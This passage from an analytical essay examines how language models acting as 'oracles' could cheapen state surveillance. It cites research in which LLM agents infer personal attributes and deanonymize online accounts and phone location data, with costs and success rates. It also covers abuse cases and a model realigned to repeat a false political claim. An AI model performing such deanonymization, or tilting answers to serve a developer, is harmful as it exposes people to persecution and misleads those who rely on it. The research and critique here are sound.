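Information probably made more difference to people outside the camps. Under Mao Zedong, the government restricted almost everyone to the place where they were registered to live. With the platform and its checkpoints, the authorities could keep Alim at home while letting other people travel to work. They could control a large population and still let workers move as the economy needed.

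In the rest of China, knowing who was involved seems to have mattered more. Facial recognition reduced unrest, while cameras alone did not, and police departments that bought it hired fewer people. But the police still had to act on what they learned. When computer records showed that a petitioner had bought a train ticket, it still took an officer to stop the petitioner from travelling.

People may also behave differently just because they think someone is watching. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, distinguishes this effect of visible cameras from the effect of systems that identify people so that officials can intervene. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people more obedient in everyday matters even without direct coercion. But the effect weakens as people get used to the cameras and reconsider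 how likely they are to get into trouble.

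## Language models reading government and commercial data

Outsiders can't tell how much language models help the Chinese police. But researchers elsewhere have tested how much these models can infer about people from ordinary text and location data, how often they make mistakes, and what they cost to run. In several of the tests the model could search the web, but otherwise it only read data and answered questions, as an oracle would.

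### Working out facts from text

Suppose someone complains on an online forum about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre found mainly in Melbourne. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave a comment like this to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and the model correctly answered that the writer came from Melbourne.

The researchers then tested nine models on 520 real profiles from the discussion site Reddit. They first read all 5,814 comments and noted what they could infer about eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. This took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched theirs 85.5 per cent of the time. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and worst on income (63 per cent). They estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and worked 240 times faster.

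The Reddit users never confirmed these inferences, so the test shows only that GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong. Deleting the obvious clues gave limited protection. After software removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still got 55 per cent of locations right, down from 86 per cent, because details like the hook turn remained.

### Putting a name to an anonymous account

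By 2026 researchers were asking much stronger models to name the person behind an online account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access who each user was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

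These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than people who post under a pseudonym to avoid being identified. People who write more are easier to identify too. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two accounts and tried to match the accounts. With the system set so that 90 per cent of its matches were right, it matched 48 per cent of the users whose two accounts had at least ten films in common, but only 3 per cent of those whose accounts had one in common.

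They also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system correctly matched 45 per cent of the profiles when it was set so that 99 per cent of its answers were right. An older statistical method matched 0.1 per cent.

In that test, every profile had a matching account. A police force trying to identify the author of an anonymous post has a harder problem, because the author may not be in its data at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how this affects precision, the share of the system's answers that are right:

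$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi W + (1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of people who have a match in the data. The system names the right match for a share $T$ of them and a wrong one for a share $W$. $F$ is the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody.

Suppose $T$ is 40 per cent, $W$ is 2 per cent and $F$ is 1 per cent. About 95 per cent of the names the system gives are right if everyone has a match, but this falls to 28 per cent if only one person in a hundred has one.

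Lermen and colleagues report that a very cautious setting could still find about 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is uncertain because, by the formula, it requires a false match rate $F$ of about one in a million, and they tested only 5,000 people without a match. They must have seen no false matches at that setting, but the test was too small to rule out a rate of one in 2,000, at which fewer than 2 per cent of the answers would be right.

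### Newer tests and defences

Wen and Li (2026) published a larger comparison, *AgentDoxx*, in October. They generated 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on a real person who had answered questions on Reddit and had a public web page. The five best of fifteen model set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people. The models also rated their own confidence, and for the six strongest set-ups, 89 to 97 per cent of the high-confidence answers were right.

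The match rate was much lower for real interviews. Among 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, Wen and Li found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4 per cent. The true number may be higher, since nobody had a list of correct answers to check against. But Wen and Li had based every fictional interview on someone with a public page, and many real people have little about themselves online.

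Mistakes can harm people who have nothing to do with the text. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model did not choose them, it named a wrong person about 82 per cent of the time.

Masking names and places gave interviewees little protection. Wen and Li masked 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee, and at least one model still did so in 85 per cent of them. Instructing the models not to identify anyone worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name while searching.

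More thorough rewriting can help. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), methods that removed a fixed set of details left 3 to 14 of 53 interviews identifiable, depending on the method and the attacking model. A method that chose what to remove from each interview left 0 to 7. Removing more detail also makes the text less useful to researchers. All these defences depend on the data holder wanting to protect people, and a government reading its own files already has the names.

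### From a phone's movements to its owner

Companies called data brokers buy and sell location records from phones. The records usually don't include the owners' names, but a buyer can still identify the owners, because a phone is generally at its owner's home at night and at their workplace during the day.

To test this, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland for *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*. They simulated three weeks of location data around each volunteer's real home and workplace, imitating the data that brokers sell. The researchers searched the web themselves and judged that 25 volunteers were identifiable. An AI agent correctly named 18 of these and gave a wrong name for one other volunteer. Each attempt took an average of 17 minutes and cost $2.24. A similar study in 2007, using much simpler software, named about 5 per cent of its subjects.

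The agent gave only 19 names, so its true error rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about a quarter. It also used Switzerland's detailed public register of buildings, and some other countries have no such register.

### What it would cost to read the Stasi archive

The Stasi could look up a name quickly but had to pay people to read files to find anything it had not indexed. The table estimates, using the author's own arithmetic, what it would cost today for a language model to read the Stasi's whole surviving archive once. Language models process text in word fragments called tokens, and AI companies charge for each token a model reads or writes.

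| | Language model | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Assumed work per page | 500 tokens read, 50 written | 1 minute |
| Assumed price | $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written | $20 an hour |
| Total work | 700 billion tokens read, 70 billion written | 23 million hours |
| Total cost | $2.1 million | $467 million |

With these assumptions, human readers would cost about 220 times as much as the model. The token prices are round numbers for a mid-priced model, and the total cost is proportional to them. At five times those prices, the model would cost $10.5 million, and human readers would still cost 44 times as much. The assumed human speed is generous, since Staab and colleagues took about 70 seconds per comment and most online comments are much shorter than a page.

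The table leaves out the cost of turning paper into text. At ten cents a page, scanning and transcribing would cost $140 million, far more than the reading. A modern government avoids most of this cost because its records are already digital.

A second question could cost less than the first if the model wrote a 50-token note on every page during the first reading. Reading all the notes would cost only $140,000. But like the Stasi's notched cards, the notes would help only with questions about what had been recorded on them. A note on who attended a meeting may not mention the book they discussed, so a question about the book might require another full reading.

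The model's errors would create more work. Suppose 10,000 pages are relevant to a question and the model finds them all, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other pages. There would be about 1.4 million false alarms, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged pages would be relevant. One person would need 13 years to check the flagged pages. A model ten times as expensive could reread them for about $21,000 and might remove most of the false alarms, unless it tended to make the same mistakes as the first model.

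Even well-funded democracies have collected more data than they could read. James Ball helped report Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that the NSA then struggled to show Congress what its mass collection had achieved. Its best example was catching one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball thinks the agency's ambition to "collect it all" exceeded its ability to analyse the data. If so, the difficulty of reading so much data gave Americans some protection, which they are now losing.

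### Buying data without a warrant

American agencies hold many records of their own and have been linking them more widely since 2025. They can also buy data from brokers, and the law restricts these purchases less than many people would expect.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. Epstein (2026) explains in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that, under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, police need a warrant to track someone through their phone's location for an extended period. But that case concerned records that the government had forced a phone company to hand over. The court did not decide what happens when a company is willing to sell such records, and agencies have taken the view that they may buy them like any other customer.

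In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. It also wrote that its staff needed approval from lawyers and senior leaders to search the location data of phones in the United States, and that they had received it five times in two and a half years. This was a real limit, but the agency had set it and could relax it.

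In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. The journalist Jason Koebler still described hiring surveillance contractors as "a way to sidestep warrant requirements" in The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026).

This gap matters more when reading is cheap. Thees and colleagues mention a broker's file, which journalists had obtained, with more than 50 billion location points from 12 million American phones. At $2.24 per phone, trying once to identify every phone's owner would cost about $27 million. That figure is also the author's arithmetic, and the attempt might fail for practical reasons, such as public directory websites blocking so many searches. But an agency could start with the few thousand phones that had been at a particular protest,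 which would cost several thousand dollars.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract prohibited using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

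The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for all lawful purposes, which would leave the law, not a supplier, to set the limits. A reasonable argument for this is that elected legislators and courts have a better claim than a company's executives to decide what the military may do. But the law places few limits on purchased data. If the Pentagon lawfully bought a million Americans' location records, an "any lawful use" contract might well let it ask a model which of these people attended protests, while a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would forbid that question. Executive orders and the Pentagon's own rules also restrict intelligence collection on Americans, but the executive branch can rewrite both.

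Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, and it got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with it.

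On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, which concerns the security of government supply chains. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

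The court's concern resembles the old problem of rulers depending on intermediaries. When a government relies on a company's model to read its files, the company gains some power over what the government can find out. The court let the Pentagon deal with this problem by dropping the supplier.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned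 similar rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not settle whether agencies may use AI to analyse data they have bought. A supplier's refusal also has limited effect if the government can get a similar model elsewhere. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continued involvement.

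### Known and feared uses in the United States

The best-documented domestic uses involve immigration. Epstein, who works for the civil-liberties group ACLU of Massachusetts, cites reporting by 404 Media on ELITE, an app that Palantir built for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be current. The State Department has also reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts as part of a programme to revoke visas. These reports give little information about how often the tools are wrong or whether they use language models.

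The evidence on the Pentagon's use of language models mostly concerns foreign targets. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in bombing Iran. The summary of *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by the lawyer Faiza Patel (2026), warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models is a surveillance tool that "could be turned on Americans". None of these accounts documents the Pentagon using a language model for mass surveillance at home.

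Ball's article goes further, imagining federal agents preparing for protests in an American city. They match anonymous accounts to purchased data, while hundreds of AI-run personas join the organizers' private chat groups. Ball presents this as hypothetical but argues that the technology already exists. The experiments support that claim for matching accounts, at least when people have written a lot online. They did not test whether AI personas could infiltrate a group, which would require agents that can take actions, not an oracle.

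### British intelligence agencies

In Britain, too, outsiders know more about what intelligence agencies could do than about what they actually do. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, concluded that the agencies "appear to be" using AI to collect and make sense of large amounts of public and private data. According to the paper, the AI can "likely" analyse people's sentiments, map their relationships, track and predict their movements and identify intelligence targets.

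The hedging is appropriate because Privacy International had to piece its findings together from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. The clearest evidence comes from the heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who said publicly in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks such as summarizing text and finding important information in "a sea of data". Their statements are evidence that the agencies use AI to reduce the work of reading, but they don't identify whose data the agencies read.

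In July 2025 the government also gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years, for technology with both civilian and security uses. Some of this money may go to AI.

Privacy International argues that the agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences", because the government exempts them from many of its AI rules. The agencies still generally need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to keep large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A 2024 law relaxed this requirement for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as some public records. Like the American rules on purchased data, that exception treats information as less sensitive if it is already available. The re-identification experiments suggest that this is a mistake, since the models identified people by combining mostly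 public details.

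## Which historical dynamics carry over to an AI oracle

An AI oracle does the reading, which is one of the five steps that turn a fact about a person into power over that person. Reading was the scarce step in only some of the cases so far.

| Case | What officials recorded | Who could ask | Scarce step | Who gained over whom | What limited or reversed the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domesday Book | Estates, their holders and values | The king's treasury | Collecting | The king, over barons and tax collectors | William's death; successors followed up little of it |
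| English parish registers | Baptisms, marriages, burials | Parishioners, parishes, magistrates | Collecting, before 1538 | Heirs and paupers, over people who denied their claims | Entries could also count against a pauper |
| Andhra Pradesh smartcards | Fingerprints, bank details, payments | The state government and its paymasters | Collecting honest reports | Workers and the state, over village officials | Officials' resistance, which nearly ended the scheme |
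| Dutch population register | Names, addresses, religion | Town halls, then the German occupiers | Enforcing | The occupiers, over Jews | Hiding; attacks on the records came too late for most |
| US census in the 1940s | Household answers, including ancestry | The Census Bureau, then other agencies | Reading, which the law restricted until 1942 | The army, over Japanese Americans | Congress restored confidentiality in 1947 |
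| West German census | Household answers | Statistical offices | Collecting, which needed cooperation | Citizens, over local administrators | Local offices ignored some safeguards |
| Stasi archive | Informants' reports, letters, calls | Stasi officers | Reading; by 1989, deciding and enforcing | The party, over citizens | Mass protest, then a law opening the files |
| Hoover's FBI | Allegations, wiretap logs, political activity | Hoover, and presidents who asked him | Reading, because the FBI controlled access | Hoover, over politicians and activists | A burglary, Hoover's death, a Senate inquiry |
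| Xinjiang platform | Movements, phones, purchases, relatives | Police and party officials | Enforcing | The regional party, over Uyghurs and junior officials | No clear reversal |
| US agencies with language models | Phone locations, online posts, agency files | Agencies that hold or buy the data | Reading, until recently | Agencies, over people in the data | Few legal limits; some suppliers' terms |

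An oracle would have helped the Stasi most, because it had more than a billion pages and too few people to read them. It would have done little for William I, who had almost nothing to read until his commissioners went out and questioned people. In the Netherlands, it might have saved the German occupiers some months of copying cards, but they would still have needed police to take people from their homes. An oracle matters most to a government that already holds a lot of data and has people to act on it, as the American and Chinese governments both do today.

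### Cheaper reading

If reading files takes almost no time or money, a secret police force can search all of them for suspects, rather than opening only the files of people it already suspects.

There is now some direct evidence that this is happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) summarizes the government cases. In China, intelligence work on religious affairs that had taken "many teams of analysts" was being done by a single office, where an AI assistant helped produce thousands of investigations a month. In Mali, one consultant for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiles dossiers on people. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most capable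 models.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such surveillance is. The number of investigations also doesn't show how many reached the right conclusion. But the cases are good evidence that such surveillance now takes much less labour.

Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Sabin that AI was making state surveillance cheaper rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. That may be true so far, but a large fall in price usually changes what people buy. A religious affairs office will investigate preachers if each investigation takes an analyst a week, but it can investigate everyone who attends the service if each one costs a few dollars.

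Automated reading also helps a government combine records from different places. An essay on AI and bureaucracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that large organizations often don't know what information they have. Paperwork in a field office in Nebraska might matter only to someone who has also seen statistics gathered in Florida. Language models can connect the two once both are machine-readable.

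The political scientist Jennifer Pan, who studies Chinese censorship, is less sure that governments will benefit. She told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that the models which help governments sort through information are also producing far more of it, so the net effect on the work of sorting is unknown. Her point applies well to social media, but much less to tax returns, phone records and hospital files, because having a chatbot doesn't lead people to generate more of them.

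An oracle therefore strengthens this dynamic and moves the shortage to the later steps. Thousands of investigations a month produce thousands of findings, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

### New questions for old records

Officials who wanted to use a register for a new purpose used to need new paperwork, such as the German occupiers' forms asking about people's grandparents. With an oracle, an official only has to type a different question.

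Suppose a city's transport authority records every journey made with a fare card. To plan a timetable, it asks an oracle how many people use a certain bus route. The police could then ask the same oracle which cardholders got off near the main square on all three days of a protest. Nobody would have to design a new form to collect this information, and the cardholders would not notice the search.

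The system in Mali is a real example. It collects data from the country's mobile operators, which keep customer records to connect calls and send bills. The consultant had to build the system first, but each further use may need little more than a new question.

Repurposing state records used to involve many people, any of whom might object or keep a copy of the order. This was a weak safeguard, and it failed in the Netherlands, but it helped to expose the FBI's covert programmes. An analyst who can question an oracle without anyone else's help needs no clerks, and leaves no record unless the system keeps a log.

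An oracle also weakens the protection people get when the state has never recorded a fact about them. Dutch clerks would have needed years to trace everyone's grandparents through the old registers. An oracle with scanned copies could do much of that work in days, and could guess missing information from surnames and addresses. A government might use these guesses even though some would be wrong.

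An AI oracle makes it easier to repurpose data and harder to notice when this happens. Limiting which data an agency may collect does less good than it used to, because an oracle can use the same data to answer many different questions.

### From interpreters to model builders

Rulers have long had to worry about the people who read for them. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives an example from Tang dynasty China. After a major rebellion, the emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports in front of the emperor and delay others. They could sometimes influence him without falsifying anything, because he had limited time and would treat whatever reached him first as urgent.

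Roberts told Truex that a government that relies on a machine for surveillance may no longer have to rely on people whose incentives differ from its own. With an oracle, a ruler could ask about a province without going through the governor, much as William I's treasury could value a dead baron's lands without asking the heir.

But the ruler then depends on whoever built the oracle. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a censor's toolkit, warns that a company can promote its own agenda with the same methods that make a model safe. It mentions a model that was realigned to repeat claims about a supposed white genocide in South Africa. A Tang eunuch who handled reports could mislead one emperor about them, but a model's developer could simultaneously tilt the answers given to every ministry that uses the model.

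Governments can partly escape this by changing suppliers. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the surveillance operations it found, and Klein said that some users then moved to open-source models. Mali's government ended up running its system locally on other models. Running a model locally protects a government from being cut off, but not from a bias the developer trained into it. Officials could compare answers from two developers' models, as William's second set of commissioners checked the work of the first. This check is weaker if both models learned from much the same text.

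Lower officials will also look for ways to influence the answers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes how China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, which the officials learned to manipulate. If the leaders switch to reports written by a language model, the officials can still direct their staff to make them look good in the internal documents that the model reads. Whoever words the question also has some influence, because a model's answer may change with the wording.

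A ruler may struggle to notice any of this. *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, an essay that applies Scott's ideas to software, argues that AI can make the world legible to something other than the person in charge. The emperor could at least question his eunuchs separately and watch who grew rich, but an oracle's answers give a ruler much less evidence of who shaped them.

An AI oracle changes which intermediaries a government depends on more than how much it depends on them. A government that trains its own models and employs engineers it trusts could greatly reduce this dependence, but one that buys a model from abroad may replace many unreliable interpreters with a single powerful supplier.

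### Free text and hidden categories

States used to need everyone's answers in the same form. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) call the results thin descriptions. These are numbers, such as test scores or hospital readmission rates, that officials can compare but that leave out context. A thick description, such as a nurse's account of how a patient is coping at home, keeps the context. Until recently only people could read thick descriptions, so no organization could use millions of them. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do at least part of this reading, and they hope this will help institutions notice what matters to people.

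An AI oracle could spare people some of the pressure that states used to put on them to be easy to identify in records. Governor Clavería gave Filipinos new surnames because his clerks could not otherwise tell them apart. An oracle could probably distinguish two men called Juan by the trades and relatives listed in their records. But police, who once had to search for a list of forbidden words, could also use it to search a million letters for resentment.

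The oracle still uses categories, and they are harder to see. Suppose an official asks which of 50,000 letters are hostile to the government, and one letter says the mayor should resign because of the potholes. Whether it counts as hostile depends on how developers trained the model and how the official worded the question, and nobody has written down a rule. Researchers could at least read Xinjiang's list of suspicious types and point out its absurdities, whereas a leaked language model would contain billions of numbers and no such list.

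The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay compares this to a quarrel over wheat in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting it. Owners of the elevators that stored the grain learned to mix good grain with bad until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked technical. People whom an oracle misjudges may have even more trouble, since they may not know which categories it used.

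Outsiders do have the advantage that they can give the model a thousand versions of the pothole letter and see which ones it flags, which they could never have done with a Stasi officer. But they need access to the model and to the exact question it is asked.

People who differ from the majority have the most reason to test an AI oracle. Developers train models to do well on average, so the models tend to do worse on unusual cases. A model that was trained on few letters written in a minority's dialect is more likely to misread them, and may not indicate that its reading is uncertain.

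### What people hide from a reader

People who know that the government reads their messages are careful about what they write, as are officials who know that their superiors read their reports. Suppose 20 per cent of people in one district dislike the government and half of them say so online. In a second district, where the police are harsher, 60 per cent dislike it but only a tenth of them say so. An oracle that took the messages at face value would put discontent at 10 per cent in the first district and 6 per cent in the second, so the ruler would worry about the wrong district.

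Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that this problem makes AI a trap for autocrats. The extract in DesPardes' *How AI Distorts Decision-Making and Makes Dictators More Dangerous* explains that democracies learn from votes and open criticism whether a policy works, while autocracies have had to rely on sources such as petitions and secret opinion surveys. A model trained on what frightened people say will tend to produce output suggesting that all is well, so machine learning is less of a solution than it looks. According to MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*, Farrell and colleagues concluded that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

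Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An oracle given only those figures would also have overestimated the harvests.

Later research supports part of the argument. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang combined an experiment with censorship data from China and found that AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. Under repression, people censor themselves, which leaves few examples of forbidden opinions for training a model. When people suddenly speak up in a crisis, they use language that was not in the training data.

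Foreign data help fill the gap. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that a censorship model improved significantly once researchers added posts by Chinese-speaking Twitter users, who could write more freely. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, replies that such data help only partly, because people inside China use puns and code words that rarely appear abroad. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist in exile, suggests that Chinese people on foreign platforms should write plainly so that censors can't learn the code words from their posts. Chinese platforms still employ people to judge ambiguous cases.

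The evidence against Farrell and colleagues concerns a different use of AI. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduced unrest in China. Faces in a crowd and phone movements are harder to falsify than opinions. The Chinese office in Anthropic's report was investigating particular people, so it did not need to know what the whole country thought. Language models have also changed since 2022. Yang's problem is worst for a model trained mainly on domestic posts, but today's large models are trained on a great deal of uncensored text from elsewhere.

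The evidence suggests that the 2022 argument is right about questions of public support but mostly wrong about identifying individual opponents. An autocrat who asks an oracle whether people support him will probably get a poor answer, but he may get a good one if he asks who wrote an anonymous pamphlet. He could then be very effective at finding opponents while misunderstanding why so many people oppose him.

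A better oracle might at least estimate its own uncertainty accurately. LawZero's planned predictor would store a harvest report as a claim by an official with reasons to exaggerate, and could compare it with satellite pictures of the fields. If asked about public opinion in the harsher district, it should give a wide range instead of a reassuring 6 per cent. But it could not recover opinions that people had never expressed.

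Autocrats may also damage their own oracles. Pan was using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to plan a family visit to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up in the conversation, and the application deleted the whole exchange. A government could keep an uncensored version for its analysts, but they might still hesitate to ask it about the Tiananmen Square massacre if their superiors could see the question.

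### Wrong names and the right to appeal

Suppose a government asks an oracle to search the records of all 10 million people in a country for 1,000 targets, and the oracle detects 95 per cent of them. The number of innocent people it also names depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent people it wrongly flags.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets named | 950 | 950 |
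| Innocent people named | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of names that are right | 0.9% | 49% |
| Officers needed for a year, at 20 hours a name | about 1,260 | about 24 |

(The last row assumes that an officer works 1,600 hours a year.)

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use similar arithmetic to argue that AI cannot deliver a perfect police state. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and flags thousands of innocent people. They add that no amount of processing power can change this.

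They are right that any given model involves a trade-off. If the government sets it to flag people on weaker evidence, it will catch more targets but also flag more innocent people. But a better model can reduce both missed targets and false alarms. In the table, cutting the false-alarm rate to a hundredth of its original level raises the share of flagged people who are real targets from less than 1 per cent to about half, even though targets are just as rare.

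A government might wrongly flag fewer innocent people by adding a second reading, as in the Stasi example. If two models each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.01 per cent would be flagged by both. The second model would also miss some real targets, leaving about 900 of the 950 flagged by the first. The gain would be smaller if something like a forged letter led both models to make the same mistake.

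Whether such accuracy is possible also depends on the question. The records may contain nearly conclusive evidence of who attended a meeting last year, but they cannot contain such evidence of who will join a protest next year, because many people have not decided. Similarly, Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI works well when the police already have a suspect to identify, and much less well when the police ask it to pick out risky people from the whole population.

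The more accurate oracle lets a ruler use far fewer officers, and it also removes a restraint. A government that arrested everyone on the longer list would detain one person in a hundred, and most families would know somebody who had been arrested despite doing nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect mistakes on that scale to provoke a backlash that forces the government to relent. With the more accurate oracle, the government could arrest all 1,950 people on its list, and few people would know any of the innocent ones.

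Greater accuracy helps innocent people as a group, because it takes about 99,000 of them off the list. But the thousand who remain may be worse off than before. An officer with the longer list soon learns that nearly everyone on it is innocent. About half the people on the shorter list are guilty, so the officer has less reason to believe a denial.

Whether a more accurate oracle does good also depends on whom the government is looking for. Almost everyone benefits when the police find the 1,000 if they are planning bombings, but if they have written leaflets against the president, they are innocent in any sense that should matter, and the oracle's accuracy makes them easier to catch.

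People who are wrongly named need a way to appeal, and China's pandemic health codes show what can happen without one. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red one could confine them to their home. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that people received red codes without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings, and to outsiders these codes looked the same as ones given for medical reasons.

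An oracle's answers could become just as final even if no law made them so. Niu argues that approving a polished draft takes less work than going back to the records behind it, so an official who formally makes the decision may end up only signing it. Niu also found that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Those countries may have had fewer failures or only less visible ones, and the data fit both explanations.

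Without appeals, the government cannot find out how accurate its oracle is. A police force that treats every flagged person as guilty will count false alarms as correct identifications. To be reasonably confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 per cent, the government would have to test the oracle on about 30,000 people it knew to be innocent and see no false alarms.

An oracle could also make appeals easier than they were with Domesday Book or a Stasi file. It could list the documents behind an answer, and the accused could ask another model to check them for errors. It could also print a probability beside each name, which in the more accurate case would average about 49 per cent. An officer who saw a number like that might investigate before making an arrest. Whether the oracle's answers are final will therefore depend partly on what the government chooses to show and to whom.

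### What a set of bad cases can show

Half the cases in the table involve persecution or political abuse, and historians studied them closely because they went so badly. A town register that was used for a century only to assign school places gets much less attention. A reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often records lead to disaster, and may expect oracles to lead to it just as often.

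The objection is correct about frequency. Ten cases chosen for their interest cannot show what share of record systems governments abuse, and most censuses hurt nobody. The cases also leave out most of the harm that comes from having no records, such as the malaria deaths that went unregistered in Natal. A reader therefore cannot use this table to estimate the chance that a government would misuse an oracle.

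But some abuses are missing from the history too. The Census Bureau's release of names stayed hidden for decades, and Hoover's staff destroyed many of his papers. We know only about the abuses that left evidence, so it isn't obvious that the known cases exaggerate how much abuse there was.

The cases are more useful for showing how a harm came about and what hindered it. One case is enough to show that an occupying army can use an ordinary register, and a few more can show that the result depended on police, courts and places to hide. The cases don't have to be typical to show either.

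The historical dynamics may still fail to carry over to AI, because no past government could read everything it had. The effect of making reading ten times cheaper may be a poor guide to the effect of making it hundreds of times cheaper. Experts' forecasts also have a mixed record. Pan recalled that people greeted social media as a liberation technology, but that it did not bring the democratization they expected. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) questions the opposite assumption, that AI favours autocracies because they face fewer constraints.

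The worst cases also involved records that only the government could read. Jews in Amsterdam could not search the German police's files to learn when a raid was coming, and members of Congress could not check what Hoover had on them. Courts, journalists and legislators, however, can use language models too. The Church Committee's staff had to work through the FBI's paperwork by hand. A similar inquiry today could ask an oracle to find every memo that contradicted the bureau's own summaries, if investigators could obtain the memos.

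## How far an AI that only answers questions limits its owner

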